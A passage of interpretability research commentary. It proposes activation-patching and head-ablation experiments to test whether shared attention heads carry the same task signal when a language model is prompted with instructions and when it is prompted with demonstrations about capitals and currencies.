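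A shared head can also produce the same output from different information. The instruction "The capital city of Japan is" contains the word "city", so a head could write "cities" by copying from the prompt. With "Korea: Seoul; Japan:", the model first has to infer the relation between Korea and Seoul. The two prompts would then reach the same result through different steps. Blocking the head's attention to "city" in the instruction would help distinguish copying from a more general process.

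These studies also ranked only attention heads, so they would miss any difference in how the MLPs combine the task with the country under the two prompts.

To test claim 5 more directly, a researcher could patch the lexical task heads' outputs from an instruction to name a currency into a run with demonstrations of capitals. If the heads supply the task to the same later step under both prompts, the answer for Japan should change from "Tokyo" to "yen". The researcher could then patch in the other direction, from demonstrations of currencies into an instruction to name a capital, and repeat both tests with the retrieval heads disabled. If disabling them blocks the change in only one direction, the shared task heads act through different later components under the two prompts.
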